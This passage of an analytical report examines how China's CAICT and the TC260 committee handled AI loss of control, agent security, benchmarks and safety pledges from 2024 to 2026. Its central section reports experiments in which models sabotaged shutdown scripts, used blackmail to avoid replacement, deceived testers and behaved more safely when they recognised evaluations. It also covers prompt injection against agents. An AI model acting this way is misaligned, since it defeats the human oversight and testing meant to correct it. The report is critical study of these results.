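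Elsewhere TC260 gave more helpful advice. It asked developers to create reliable alignment algorithms to control ethical risks. It also asked users in sensitive fields to make sure that AI acts with human authorisation and stays under human control, and to be ready to switch quickly to manual work. These guidelines are not binding and include no test of whether a system would obey, but they are still more demanding than CAICT's procedure.

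CAICT did not mention the TC260 framework, although it listed Chinese rules, the NIST risk framework from the United States and the work of several foreign institutes. CAICT probably knew about the TC260 framework, because the two bodies had overlapping interests and CAICT's experts had sat on the committee's working groups. Rivalry may explain the omission, since CAICT answers to the industry ministry, while the Cyberspace Administration supervised TC260's work on the later third edition of the framework.

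By the time of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 had adopted derived risks as a third category, using the same Chinese word as CAICT. Preventing loss of control had also become one of the framework's five guiding principles; the first edition had four, none of them on that subject. *Framework 3.0* says in its preface that AI models have begun to show signs of improving themselves, and that people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what they can foresee and control.

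## The 2025 report: agents, deception and resistance to shutdown

CAICT published its next report on AI risk in January 2026, a little over a year after the Risk Governance Report. It kept the division into inherent and derived risks and again wrote for industry, so these two reports are easier to compare than most of the earlier ones. The biggest change is a passage of less than a page that has no equivalent in the 2024 report. It describes AI models that sabotaged their own shutdown, resorted to blackmail and behaved better when they recognised that they were being tested.

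### Agents as systems that carry out tasks

CAICT wrote that agents join perception, decision and action in a closed loop, which turns a model from a "language generator" into a "task executor". A chatbot can answer a question about flights to Chengdu, but an agent can also check the flights against a calendar and buy a ticket. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告* (2026), a survey of the AI industry from the same month, also described agents as a step towards models that make decisions and carry them out on their own.

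The risks that CAICT named for agents are mostly security problems. Some of the software for building agents accepts any request from the same computer without checking who sent it. Attackers can also exploit flaws in how an agent calls its tools to gain unauthorized permissions or run their own code on the machine remotely. For example, if an office agent can read a company's files and accepts all local requests, a malicious web page in an employee's browser might send it a request from the same computer, and the agent would treat this as an order from its owner.

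CAICT's remedies concern permissions and identity. It recommended three layers of "guardrails" to block sensitive words, check for harmful intent and limit what agents may do. Its example of the third layer was Watch Mode, a feature of the agent that OpenAI released in July 2025. The agent pauses if the user leaves the session while it is using their email or bank account. It also asks for confirmation before important actions that affect the outside world. For identity, CAICT mentioned Scalekit, a company that checks who is calling an agent and controls what the agent does with other companies' tools.

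CAICT also hosted a forum in July 2025 where a report on agents in phones and other devices was presented, according to AntTech's *Securing AI Agents on Devices by 2025*. The report proposed protecting individual agents, the connections between agents, and the devices themselves.

An identity check shows which agent is acting and for whom, but not the agent's goal. The customer-service agent that closes complaints without solving them would pass the check, because it has a valid identity and permission to close complaints. Limits on permissions would help more, since an agent that can't read private email can't use it for blackmail, whatever its goal. CAICT recommended such limits but didn't connect them to the problem of agents with harmful goals.

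CAICT also put the two subjects in different halves of its scheme, with security holes in agents under derived risks and resistance to shutdown under inherent risks. In 2024, however, it had treated holes in AI software as inherent risks. The passage on deceptive models also uses a different Chinese word for "agent", *daili* (代理) instead of *zhinengti* (智能体). Someone may have translated that sentence from an English summary without linking it to CAICT's discussion of agents.

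In the report's chapter on finance, CAICT described a scheme that grades AI systems by autonomy, from L1 to L4, and separately grades the risk of each use. The risk grade depends on whether the system affects customers' money, the institution's own money or the wider market. The scheme resembles CAICT's 2022 proposal to sort AI by how much it does on its own, and shows that the idea had reached at least one industry. CAICT did not explain how the four levels differ.

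### From emergent abilities to loss of control

CAICT explains in two passages how AI might become uncontrollable. Near the start of the report, it wrote that the limits of large models are unclear and change quickly, so the problems go beyond ordinary security holes to include poor judgement by the model, failed value alignment and even loss of control over the technology.

The second passage gives more of the reasoning. As in 2023, CAICT pointed out that nobody can predict which abilities will emerge in larger models. It added that developers can't set precise limits on these abilities through training. It concluded that emergence can easily make a model's behaviour uncontrollable, and then discussed the shutdown experiments.

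This argument explains why a model that suddenly becomes good at logic may be better able to get round a shutdown command, but not why it would do so. CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences made the same unsupported inference in 2023, when they used a story about a threatening chatbot to illustrate emergence. The evidence in the 2025 report is much better but still doesn't support the explanation.

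CAICT again left "loss of control" undefined. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. The glossary distinguished two meanings: a thing fails to work according to set rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A faulty car fits the first meaning, and an AI system that nobody can stop fits both. CAICT's phrase "technology out of control" could have either meaning.

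CAICT admitted that its understanding of AI safety was limited because it was based on current technology and known risks. It said views of AI safety would have to change as the technology changed.

### The shutdown tests

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models from several companies a series of very simple maths problems to solve one at a time. Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* reports that the instructions told the models a message might announce a shutdown before they had finished, and asked them to allow it. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* says the warning came after the third problem, and the shutdown was due when the model asked for the next one. A model could therefore finish the series only by disabling the shutdown script.

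Palisade ran the test 100 times on each model. OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the script in 12 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. These models replaced the script with instructions to skip the shutdown, then went on to solve all the problems. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok allowed the shutdown in every run that included the instruction to do so.

CAICT named the right three models and gave the correct figure for o3. But it wrote that the models had bypassed or damaged the script in "a large number of tests", when they had done so in 20 out of 300. It didn't mention that the other companies' models had complied, so readers could easily think that all advanced models resist shutdown.

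Some of the counts are also too small to compare. If a model never resists in 100 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, so the single case for o4-mini doesn't show that it was more likely to resist than Claude. The results for o3 and codex-mini are much harder to attribute to chance.

CAICT left out Palisade's hypothesis about why the models resisted shutdown. OpenAI had trained o3 and similar models through reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems, and developers might have accidentally rewarded them more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions. The models might then have treated the shutdown script as another obstacle. Palisade planned further experiments, but its hypothesis does explain why a model might resist, which emergence does not.

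Palisade's count and its proposed cause together come close to the third degree on the four-degree scale. CAICT adopted only the count, so its report gave evidence of resistance to shutdown but no suitable mechanism for it. The test also didn't show loss of control, because the models changed a script during an experiment and nothing suggests that Palisade had trouble stopping them. But it gave CAICT a real case of AI systems disobeying a clear instruction to allow shutdown when no attacker was involved, which its earlier reports had lacked.

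### The blackmail test

CAICT next described Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025. It wrote that in safety tests the model had shown an ability for "strategic deception" and had used blackmail in as many as 84% of cases to force testers to stop a shutdown. Its source was a trade magazine article, Campus Technology's *New Anthropic AI Models Demonstrate Coding Prowess, Behavior Risks* (2025), which took the figure from Anthropic's system card, the company's own account of its tests.

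According to the system card, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model had access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

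Anthropic designed the test so that the model could only use blackmail or accept its replacement. When the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as sending pleas to the people who would decide. The 84% figure therefore measures how often the model chose blackmail in this test, and provides very little evidence of how often it would do so in an ordinary office.

Campus Technology, CAICT's source, mentioned the limited options and quoted Anthropic's comment that such extreme acts were "rare and difficult to elicit". CAICT left out both points, which a company would need to judge how likely the danger was.

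"Deception" is also the wrong word for this behaviour. "Coercion", which CAICT used too when it introduced the example, fits much better. Blackmail works only if the victim knows about the threat, and Anthropic found that the model nearly always described its extreme actions openly. Anthropic also found little evidence of systematic deception or hidden goals in any version it tested.

The phrase "strategic deception" appears in the system card, not the magazine article. It is in findings by Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested an early version of the model. Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other advanced model it had studied. The model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms. Apollo advised against releasing that version or using it within the company.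 CAICT may have merged Apollo's finding with the separate blackmail result.

We can't tell from the early version's behaviour exactly what the released model would do. Anthropic thought the results came largely from the early model's readiness to obey harmful instructions, a fault Anthropic later reduced. In most of its tests, Apollo also told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". But Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final model, and relied on similar tests of its own when it judged that the model behaved roughly like others already in use. CAICT was right to treat the subject as serious, but its short account combined two models, two sets of tests and two kinds of behaviour.

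### Models that behave better in tests

CAICT then warned that advanced models might learn to evade tests. It wrote that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 tended to hide their aims in some extreme situations and had even tried to avoid evaluation. It gave no separate source for this.

Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4 offer little support. The company found no significant signs of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse in a test to hide what it can do. In one influenza evaluation, a version without the usual safeguards planned to give less detailed answers in around 2% of cases, apparently to avoid causing harm. Apollo, however, found that the early version could sandbag when good results would lead to its removal from service. The final model sometimes noted that it was probably undergoing a safety test, which is different from trying to evade one.

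The best evidence here comes from *Evaluation Faking* by Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who tested models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters on two standard sets of harmful requests. They varied how much the models could learn about the test, and used another model to check each model's written reasoning for signs that it had recognised an evaluation. This monitor was right in 95% of 400 sampled cases.

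The table gives some of their results on one set of 313 forbidden requests, with an added role-play designed to get past a model's safeguards. The first number is the share of safe responses, and the number in brackets is how often the model's reasoning mentioned a test. In the last column, the models could see records of their five most recent test questions, background information on safety tests, and a prompt to consider whether they were in one.

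| Model | No hint | Told about the test | Records of recent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% (0%) | 12% (8%) | 8% (2%) |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | 9% (12%) | 40% (43%) | 58% (60%) |
| Mistral Large | 3% (0%) | 78% (74%) | 92% (97%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% (3%) | 100% (94%) | 93% (55%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 1% (6%) | 34% (80%) | 7% (92%) |

According to CAICT, the study showed that models with strong reasoning and memory intentionally act more safely in tests and return to their usual behaviour in real environments. CAICT said researchers had seen this especially in reasoning models with 32 to 671 billion parameters and in agents with memory.

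Memory and size did matter, but much of the rest is overstated. Mistral Large, which isn't a reasoning model, changed its behaviour far more than DeepSeek-R1. R1 often recognised the test and answered the harmful request anyway, so recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. The study also didn't observe models in real use. Even when Fan and colleagues gave the models records of ordinary conversations, they took the next request from a set of test questions.

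The word "intentionally" is the most important error, because Fan and colleagues deliberately avoided calling the behaviour strategic. They thought some of it might come from training data that shows people adapting to being judged, such as students guessing what an examiner wants. A model that had learned this pattern could act more safely in a test without any plan to mislead its developers. Records of earlier tests might also make a model more likely to repeat its earlier refusals.

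Fan and colleagues worked at Fudan University in Shanghai, and most of the models they tested were Chinese. CAICT cited the study without naming the university or any of the models. The only models it named in this passage were from OpenAI and Anthropic, so its readers in Chinese industry might have seen the behaviour as a foreign problem. The slide version of the report included a Chinese example, according to ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter on Chinese writing about AI. In a chess game in February 2025, DeepSeek convinced ChatGPT that the rules had changed, made illegal moves and won.

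CAICT advised developers to explore "autonomy tests" for models that appear to follow the rules while breaking them. All the studies it cited for this were foreign.

CAICT discussed most of its training advice separately, under "safety alignment". It recommended training models on examples of safe and unsafe answers, then using a reward model to compare several answers to the same prompt. CAICT hoped training would teach models the real difference between safe and dangerous behaviour as well as surface rules.

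But the last step is also a form of reinforcement learning, the general method that Palisade suspected of causing resistance to shutdown. The method's effect depends on what developers reward, so it isn't unsafe in itself. The experiments had almost no effect on CAICT's training advice, though CAICT could have used Palisade's hypothesis to warn developers against rewarding models more for finishing a task than for obeying an order to stop.

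### The wrong version of OpenAI's framework

CAICT recommended that companies decide in advance how much risk they would accept from advanced AI. Its example was the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for models that might cause very serious harm. CAICT named and cited version 2 of the framework, but its description matches version 1.

The table compares CAICT's summary with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which was version 1, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2.

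| Feature | CAICT's summary of "version 2" | Version 1, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main areas of risk | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; persuasion; autonomy | The same four, in the same order | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Four | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
| Models OpenAI may release | Medium risk or below | Medium risk or below, after safeguards | High capability too, if safeguards reduce the risk enough |
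| Safety advisory group | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the advisory group is correct for version 2, and version 1 has it too. CAICT translated "persuasion" as *shuike nengli* (说客能力), roughly "the ability of a lobbyist".

The changes were easy to find. OpenAI listed them at the end of version 2, saying it had dropped the terms "low" and "medium" and would handle persuasion separately. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the change on persuasion in *Fortune* the day after the update. CAICT's report came out nine months later.

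Most likely, someone took an old summary of version 1 and added the new title and link. Two other web links in the report have a tag showing they came from ChatGPT, so the team seems to have found at least some foreign sources through a chatbot. An outdated chatbot answer could have caused the mistake, but the link to OpenAI's framework has no such tag.

The error matters because version 2 contains more about the behaviour that worried CAICT. OpenAI had added several "research categories", dangers it wanted to understand better before setting firm limits. One is sandbagging, which OpenAI defined as test behaviour that differs significantly from a model's performance in real conditions. Another covers models that can survive and copy themselves, resist shutdown and acquire resources. A third covers models that undermine their safeguards, including through deception. These correspond closely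 to the three kinds of behaviour in CAICT's passage on experiments, but CAICT mentioned none of the categories.

Version 2 also lists safeguards for a model whose own aims cause harm, separately from those for malicious users. For example, developers might show that a model lacks the ability to act alone, or that people and other AI systems can detect and stop its harmful actions. OpenAI would require such safeguards before using a model with high cybersecurity ability internally on a large scale. For critical abilities, it would halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. These ideas were useful to borrow because CAICT's 2024 procedure largely did not cover internal use and development.

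CAICT chose relevant experiments and reported Palisade's result for o3 correctly. It noticed new concerns from abroad quickly, but often passed over details that would have helped companies act on them, as its mistakes about Claude, the Fudan study and OpenAI's framework show.

### Industry's more immediate problems

The experiments had little influence on what CAICT wanted companies to do first. CAICT wrote that the world had shifted its attention from broad risks to specific safety problems in the development of industry, and was putting more emphasis on gaining the benefits of AI. It noted that France had called its February 2025 meeting an "action" summit instead of a safety summit. The United States had also renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

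Some governments had moved towards practical industrial questions, but the report contains evidence that others were making rules for severe risks at the same time. CAICT reported a December 2025 law in New York that set safety limits for the most advanced models. It also reported that Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and other scientists signed a statement in Shanghai in July 2025 that called for red lines for the behaviour of AI.

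CAICT's own evidence on hallucination was stronger. Tests by its AI Institute found that language models hallucinated more than 10% of the time, and models that also handle images or other media more than 30%. CAICT did not say how many questions or models the tests included. The slides that Ding described in ChinAI covered 15 models, whose hallucination rates varied widely but were all above 10%.

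CAICT explained how hallucination arises much as the 2023 blue paper had. It asked developers to test for it by comparing answers with reliable sources and checking whether they matched the user's question and the earlier conversation. For medicine, it recommended systems that search a trusted collection of information before answering. CAICT also had its own evidence on hallucination, whereas for resistance to shutdown it relied on one correct figure from abroad and didn't turn Palisade's experiment into a test for developers.

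A company has good reasons to deal with hallucination first. A bank's chatbot that invents an interest rate can harm a customer today, and the bank can check the chatbot's answers against the real rates. The bank has much less chance of learning why a model it bought from someone else resisted shutdown in a laboratory. A developer has a better chance, because it controls the training and can repeat Palisade's test. CAICT's framework had separate advice for developers, so CAICT could have asked them to investigate resistance to shutdown without adding to the bank's work.

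The chapters on particular industries follow the same priorities. CAICT discussed unsuitable answers and biased credit decisions in finance, and poor data and hallucination in medicine. Its discussion of energy came closest to addressing human control. New smart power plants and coal-processing projects must be able to detect abnormal behaviour in AI while it runs and return safely to an earlier state. This safeguard could stop a misbehaving system whatever the cause, provided the system can't disable it, but CAICT presented it as protection against attacks on industrial networks.

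CAICT also recognised a problem with the method it had recommended in 2024. It wrote that companies would find it hard to calculate the probability of events such as job losses or the use of AI in biological and chemical weapons. The probability of loss of control is also hard to calculate, but CAICT didn't include it among the examples. It didn't suggest how a company should decide what to do when it can't estimate the probability.

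### The distant future and TC260

In its outlook, CAICT set out four priorities for the short and medium term. Companies should be able to trace AI-generated content to its source, and they should make important decisions easier to explain. They should also follow a regular cycle of planning, carrying out, checking and improving AI management. The fourth priority was to develop safety tests for particular industries. None of the four deals directly with deception or resistance to shutdown.

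CAICT placed the larger danger in the distant future, when AI might grow from a tool into an actor that adapts and develops its own strategies. Such a system, it wrote, could exceed human intelligence and even become self-aware, and nobody could be sure that it would act in line with humanity's core interests. CAICT called for research on safety by design, more flexible governance and international cooperation.

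This timetable fits poorly with the rest of the report. CAICT said that advanced models were already resisting shutdown and that research on superintelligence had moved from theory to early practice. A model can disable a shutdown script without being self-aware or smarter than people, as o3 did in a task based on simple arithmetic. CAICT could reasonably expect the worst outcomes to be far off, but developers could have started testing for the early signs in 2025.

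TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, four months before CAICT's report. CAICT didn't mention it, and hadn't mentioned the first version in 2024 either. The versions before and after 2.0 both addressed loss of control separately, the earlier one as a risk and the later one in a guiding principle. CAICT's 2025 report had no separate category or principle for it. But CAICT cited experiments on resistance to shutdown, while TC260's first version had given no evidence.

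Rivalry with the Cyberspace Administration is a less convincing explanation for the omission this time, because CAICT discussed that agency's campaigns and its draft rules on AI companions. A narrower rivalry over standards could still explain it. CAICT praised a July 2025 guide to AI safety standards from MIIT/TC1, a committee under CAICT's parent, the industry ministry, so the ministry now had a standards programme that overlapped with TC260's work.

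## What CAICT tests and what companies promise, 2024 to 2026

CAICT's 2025 report advised developers to explore tests for deceptive models, but all its examples came from abroad. CAICT also runs its own tests and, through the industry alliance AIIA, has persuaded companies to sign safety pledges. These tests and pledges are better evidence than the report of what CAICT expects from industry, because a company can ignore a report but has to submit a product or sign its name to take part in them.

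### The first benchmark

CAICT and AIIA launched the AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests for large models, in April 2024. CAICT wrote in its 2024 report that the content tests had more than 500,000 inputs on subjects such as "bottom lines and red lines", information leaks, and social ethics. It had also collected over 80 templates for hostile prompts and dozens of methods that combine text with images for the attack tests. By the 2025 report, more than 30 organisations had joined and the benchmark had over a million test items.

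A "red line" in these tests is a kind of output that a model must not produce. The scientists who met in Shanghai in July 2025 used the same phrase for limits on how AI may behave. The two meanings differ because a model could avoid every forbidden subject and still resist being switched off.

Two topics in the first version came closer to the subject of human control. Jeffrey Ding translated them as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity" in ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, a 2025 review of three Chinese safety benchmarks. The first may also mean "appeals for rights", which would cover a chatbot that asks for better treatment. Content tests like these judge a model by its answers, so they could detect a chatbot that says it would like to rule people, but not one that denies any such wish and later edits a shutdown script.

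CAICT has published results about once a quarter, usually without showing which company's model got which score. The main rounds that ChinAI and the research organisation Concordia AI describe are these:

| Results | What CAICT tested | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Seven language models and nine that also handle images | How well they withstood hostile prompts |
| May 2025 | Hallucination | Hallucination only |
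| July 2025 | 15 coding models | Two at high risk, nine medium, three low, one "controllable" |
| Early 2026 | Agents that run on users' own devices | Little harmful text, but weak refusal of harmful tasks |

Ding concluded in 2025 that the benchmark's scope was shrinking. He retracted this in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* because he had missed the tests of coding models. He was still partly right, since the 2025 results covered only hallucination and coding, and the two topics on power and hostility to humanity did not reappear.

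### Coding models that write malware

The coding tests are the most thorough that CAICT has published. They covered nine models from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT built the test data from pieces of real open-source projects and added instructions that an attacker might give. The data set has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages and includes 13 methods of attack.

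Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, summarised the results. People without expertise who described what they wanted in words got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the output could have done real harm without any changes. The models refused advanced hostile prompts less than 40% of the time. When testers supplied existing code and asked for a malicious version, the models resisted in 53.7% of cases.

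CAICT worried that such models could make cyberattacks autonomous and widespread. It had a clear account of the danger, its own evidence and a test that developers could take, so misuse of coding models had reached the fourth degree of uptake. But the consequences for companies were mild. CAICT named the companies whose models it had tested but left the scores anonymous, so customers couldn't tell which two models were high-risk.

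The lowest of the four grades is "controllable risk", another loose use of "controllable". Here the word means that the danger is small enough to manage, not that people can stop the model.

### What "frontier" covers in version 2.0

CAICT's 2025 report lists five dimensions for version 2.0 of the benchmark: content, protection, application, scenario and frontier. CAICT released this version on 10 February 2026, and a later issue of AI Safety in China describes the five dimensions. The first three continue the earlier tests of output, resistance to attack and use in products. "Scenario" covers industries such as energy, finance and transport, and "frontier" covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The update also added tests for agents and agent platforms, which CAICT probably counts under application.

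CAICT's list of things to test now included deception and loss of control, but it is not clear how CAICT would test for them. Palisade's shutdown tests measured what models did. If CAICT instead asks a model whether it would accept being shut down, its test will have the same weakness as the 2024 question about power.

The first results of 2026 concerned agents on users' devices. These agents seldom produced harmful text, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. For example, an agent might decline to write a threatening message but forward one that the user had already written. This finding is useful for understanding agents that do what a bad user wants, but it does not show whether agents would resist an order to stop.

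CAICT then invited companies to register for a round of evaluations in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. Ding picked out the announcement's tests of coding models, development platforms, AI smartphones and agents that automate security work. He also noticed an "AI coding autonomy rate". In Chinese software testing, an autonomy rate can mean the share of a program that its maker wrote without relying on other people's code, so this test may measure independence from suppliers rather than how far AI acts alone.

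Concordia noted in the spring that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of version 2.0, and that nobody knew when CAICT would test the rest. No CAICT result on deception or loss of control is known for any model. On present evidence, the frontier dimension is a risk category in a testing programme but not yet a working test.

A lack of Chinese testing methods can't explain the gap at CAICT. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a Concordia report published the month after the first benchmark, counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI, some of them on how to test models for power-seeking. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed strategic deception, self-replication and AI research that escapes control in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested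 more than 20 leading models in *ForesightSafety Bench* and found widespread weaknesses, including on tests of risky agent autonomy and catastrophic risks.

### Why loss of control ranked low

CAICT explained its priorities in a separate report on AI safety, published on 24 November 2025. According to Concordia's summary, the report listed two "frontier risks" in models, "alignment resistance" and the development of self-awareness. CAICT's example of self-awareness was a case of AI agents talking to each other in a non-human language. The example is weak, because computers routinely exchange data in forms that people can't read.

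CAICT proposed ranking risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It ranked data leaks from chatbots in certain industries as a medium priority, because they do fairly little harm but are likely and involve mature technology. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence would be extremely severe, but CAICT thought it was unlikely in the near term and the technology was immature. It ranked this risk as medium to low, while calling for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

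This order is defensible for an institute with a limited testing budget. But the third criterion lowers the priority of any danger that comes from new technology, even though preparation would help most before that technology matures. CAICT also tied loss of control to general intelligence, although Palisade had already seen early signs of loss of control in existing models.

Concordia AI's monitoring also gives some reason not to wait. According to a May 2026 headline in its *AI Safety in China*, first-quarter results showed that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety related to loss of control had stagnated.

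### Six promises, and then seven

In December 2024, CAICT and AIIA published the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge for companies. Seventeen signed at first, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. DeepSeek was one of them, and the AGORA database also lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed.

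The original pledge had six clauses. In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT presented a version with seven, called the China AI Safety Commitments Framework. The table summarises the 2025 wording, which Secrss reproduced in Chinese and English. The first six clauses cover the same subjects as the original pledge, though some details may have changed.

| Clause | What a company promises |
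|---|---|
| 1. Risk management | To have a safety team with a named leader, set its own "risk baselines", take precautions when it releases open-source models, and manage risk throughout development and deployment |
| 2. Model testing | To have a red team test models before each release or update, and to check large models' reasoning and their reliability in fields such as medicine, finance and law |
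| 3. Data | To look for poisoned training data, encrypt business data and stop models from leaking secrets |
| 4. Infrastructure | To monitor software and hardware, run simulated break-ins and prepare for emergencies |
| 5. Transparency | To disclose its safety practices and its models' functions, limits and possible risks |
| 6. Frontier safety | To develop AI that does good and publish the findings; to assess and prevent misuse in "frontier fields" |
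| 7. International cooperation | To join in global discussions, share experience, and help to spread AI skills |

Clauses 3 and 4 would have suited CAICT's security specialists in 2020. Clause 2 is broader, but a company could comply with it without checking whether its model deceives testers or stops when told to.

Clause 6 is the natural place for such checks. Its heading refers to research on frontier safety, but the text is mostly about building beneficial systems and telling the public about them. CAICT said that the 2025 version had added the prevention of safety risks from frontier AI, but the new sentence in the clause covers only the abuse (滥用) of AI in frontier fields and high-risk settings, so it still concerns harm that a person intends. None of the seven clauses mentions loss of control or deception by a model.

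In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed what they had done to keep the original promises. CAICT counted 43 practices, including the structure of safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency plans. The companies had made six promises each, or 108 in total, so if each practice addressed one promise, the disclosures covered at most 40% of them. CAICT called the practices typical examples, so the companies may well have done more.

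Frontier safety research was one of the six headings for the disclosures, but none of the examples in CAICT's summary is about it. No one had verified the companies' accounts. CAICT suggested that trials in test environments and work with third parties could verify them in future.

It is also uncertain how far the expanded version binds anyone. Members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions that includes CAICT, launched it in their own name. CAICT's 2025 report gives the number of signatories only for the original pledge.

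### The missing stopping point

Singer argued that the Seoul commitments of May 2024 probably inspired the Chinese pledge directly. Both rely on self-regulation, red-teaming and openness about a model's limits, and some of their wording is identical. The Chinese version goes further on data and infrastructure security, and includes a line on open-source models.

The Seoul signatories promised to set risk thresholds and to pause development and deployment if the risk became too great. The Chinese pledge has no such promise. CAICT described the Seoul promise in its own report that same month, so it must have known about the promise when it left it out of the pledge.

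Suppose a company finds, halfway through training a model, that the model can copy itself to other machines. If the company had signed the Seoul commitments, it should already have decided whether that ability crosses a threshold, and should pause training if it can't reduce the risk. Under the Chinese pledge, it should have a safety team, a risk baseline and a red-team test before release, but it could keep all of those promises while continuing to train the model and letting its own staff use it.

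A "risk baseline" might do the same job as a threshold if a company decided in advance what it would do on reaching one. The pledge leaves that to the company. (CAICT's 2024 procedure, which was only advice, didn't cover pauses in development either.)

Singer suggested an economic reason for the omission: Beijing wanted to show support for AI after its pandemic-era crackdown on technology companies, and red lines might have looked too restrictive. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

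The two pledges differ less in practice than on paper. The Seoul commitments are also voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, so it can set them high enough to avoid having to stop. But outsiders can check a company's conduct against a published threshold. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign in Seoul, and it also signed the Chinese pledge. The other Chinese signatories made no equivalent promise about thresholds in the AIIA pledge.

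By January 2026 CAICT was describing the Seoul commitments differently. Its 2025 report says that 20 companies had signed and had promised to complete specified tests before release, but it omits the thresholds and pauses included in CAICT's 2024 summary. Someone who knew the Seoul text only from the 2025 report would think it committed companies to much the same thing as the Chinese pledge.

### Agents become the urgent subject

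CAICT's work in 2026 has focused on agents. AIIA held its plenary meeting in Beijing on 3 February. SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* lists a former vice-minister of industry and CAICT's president among the attendees. Also in February, 13 companies signed a separate AIIA pledge on agent safety.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install to carry out tasks for them, spread quickly in China in early 2026. On 5 February the industry ministry issued a warning about it through its vulnerability database. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data, and that it might misunderstand what its user wanted.

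CAICT researchers worked with two universities to find and patch a vulnerability in the software. AIIA focused on the companies that host such agents in the cloud, collecting good practices and running security tests. This focus was sensible because a few hosting companies can protect many users.

Most of this is the kind of cybersecurity work CAICT has done since 2018. The exception is the warning about misunderstood intentions, because an agent that misreads an instruction can do damage without any attacker. But that warning came from the emergency team, and fixing the problem may only require the agent to ask for confirmation.

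CAICT may face more pressure to go further. On 20 March TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, set up a working group on AI safety with Wei Kai of CAICT as one of its vice-chairs. The chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and co-authored Liu and colleagues' tests for deception and self-replication. At the first meeting he called on the group to anticipate frontier risks. CAICT left TC260's framework out of its 2024 and 2025 reports, but it now takes part in the committee's work.

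The new group's early priorities were closer to CAICT's usual interests and included agents, guardrails, data and a scheme for grading the security of AI applications. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China had observed that the first national standards on AI security likewise dealt with current harms rather than the emerging risks of frontier models. CAICT's industry standard on risk management does require controllability. This is the closest CAICT's recent work comes to imposing a duty on that subject, though companies must first know what to test.

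### Convergence, diplomacy or content control

Outside observers disagree about how much this matters. Singer argued that Chinese and Western companies were converging, citing the similar wording of their promises, the industry ministry's backing for AIIA, and the alliance's earlier self-discipline pledge. That pledge, drawn up in 2019 and 2020, helped lay the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so the newer promises might also become law.

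The precedent supports only the narrower conclusion that a promise seems most likely to become law where the state already wants a law. Recommendation algorithms and deepfakes affect public opinion, which Chinese regulators already watched closely. The same draft pledge also asked the industry to prevent AI from weakening or replacing humanity's position, but the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes don't address that.

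Others put more weight on diplomacy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), in the first detailed study of CnAISDA, found that the network had so far mainly served to represent China abroad. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, October 2025) described a body with leading experts that faced obstacles in turning ambition into influence. The expanded pledge fits this view, since CAICT presented it at a CnAISDA session attended by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and one of its two additions is a promise to cooperate internationally. The Chinese version also calls self-discipline the key to winning the trust of society, while the English version says it wins "the trust of the international community".

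But diplomacy can't explain the whole programme. The original pledge came out two months before CnAISDA existed. CAICT also published, in Chinese, a finding that most of the leading Chinese coding models it tested posed a medium or high risk, which was unlikely to improve the country's image. The Carnegie Endowment study itself reported that China had begun to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely.

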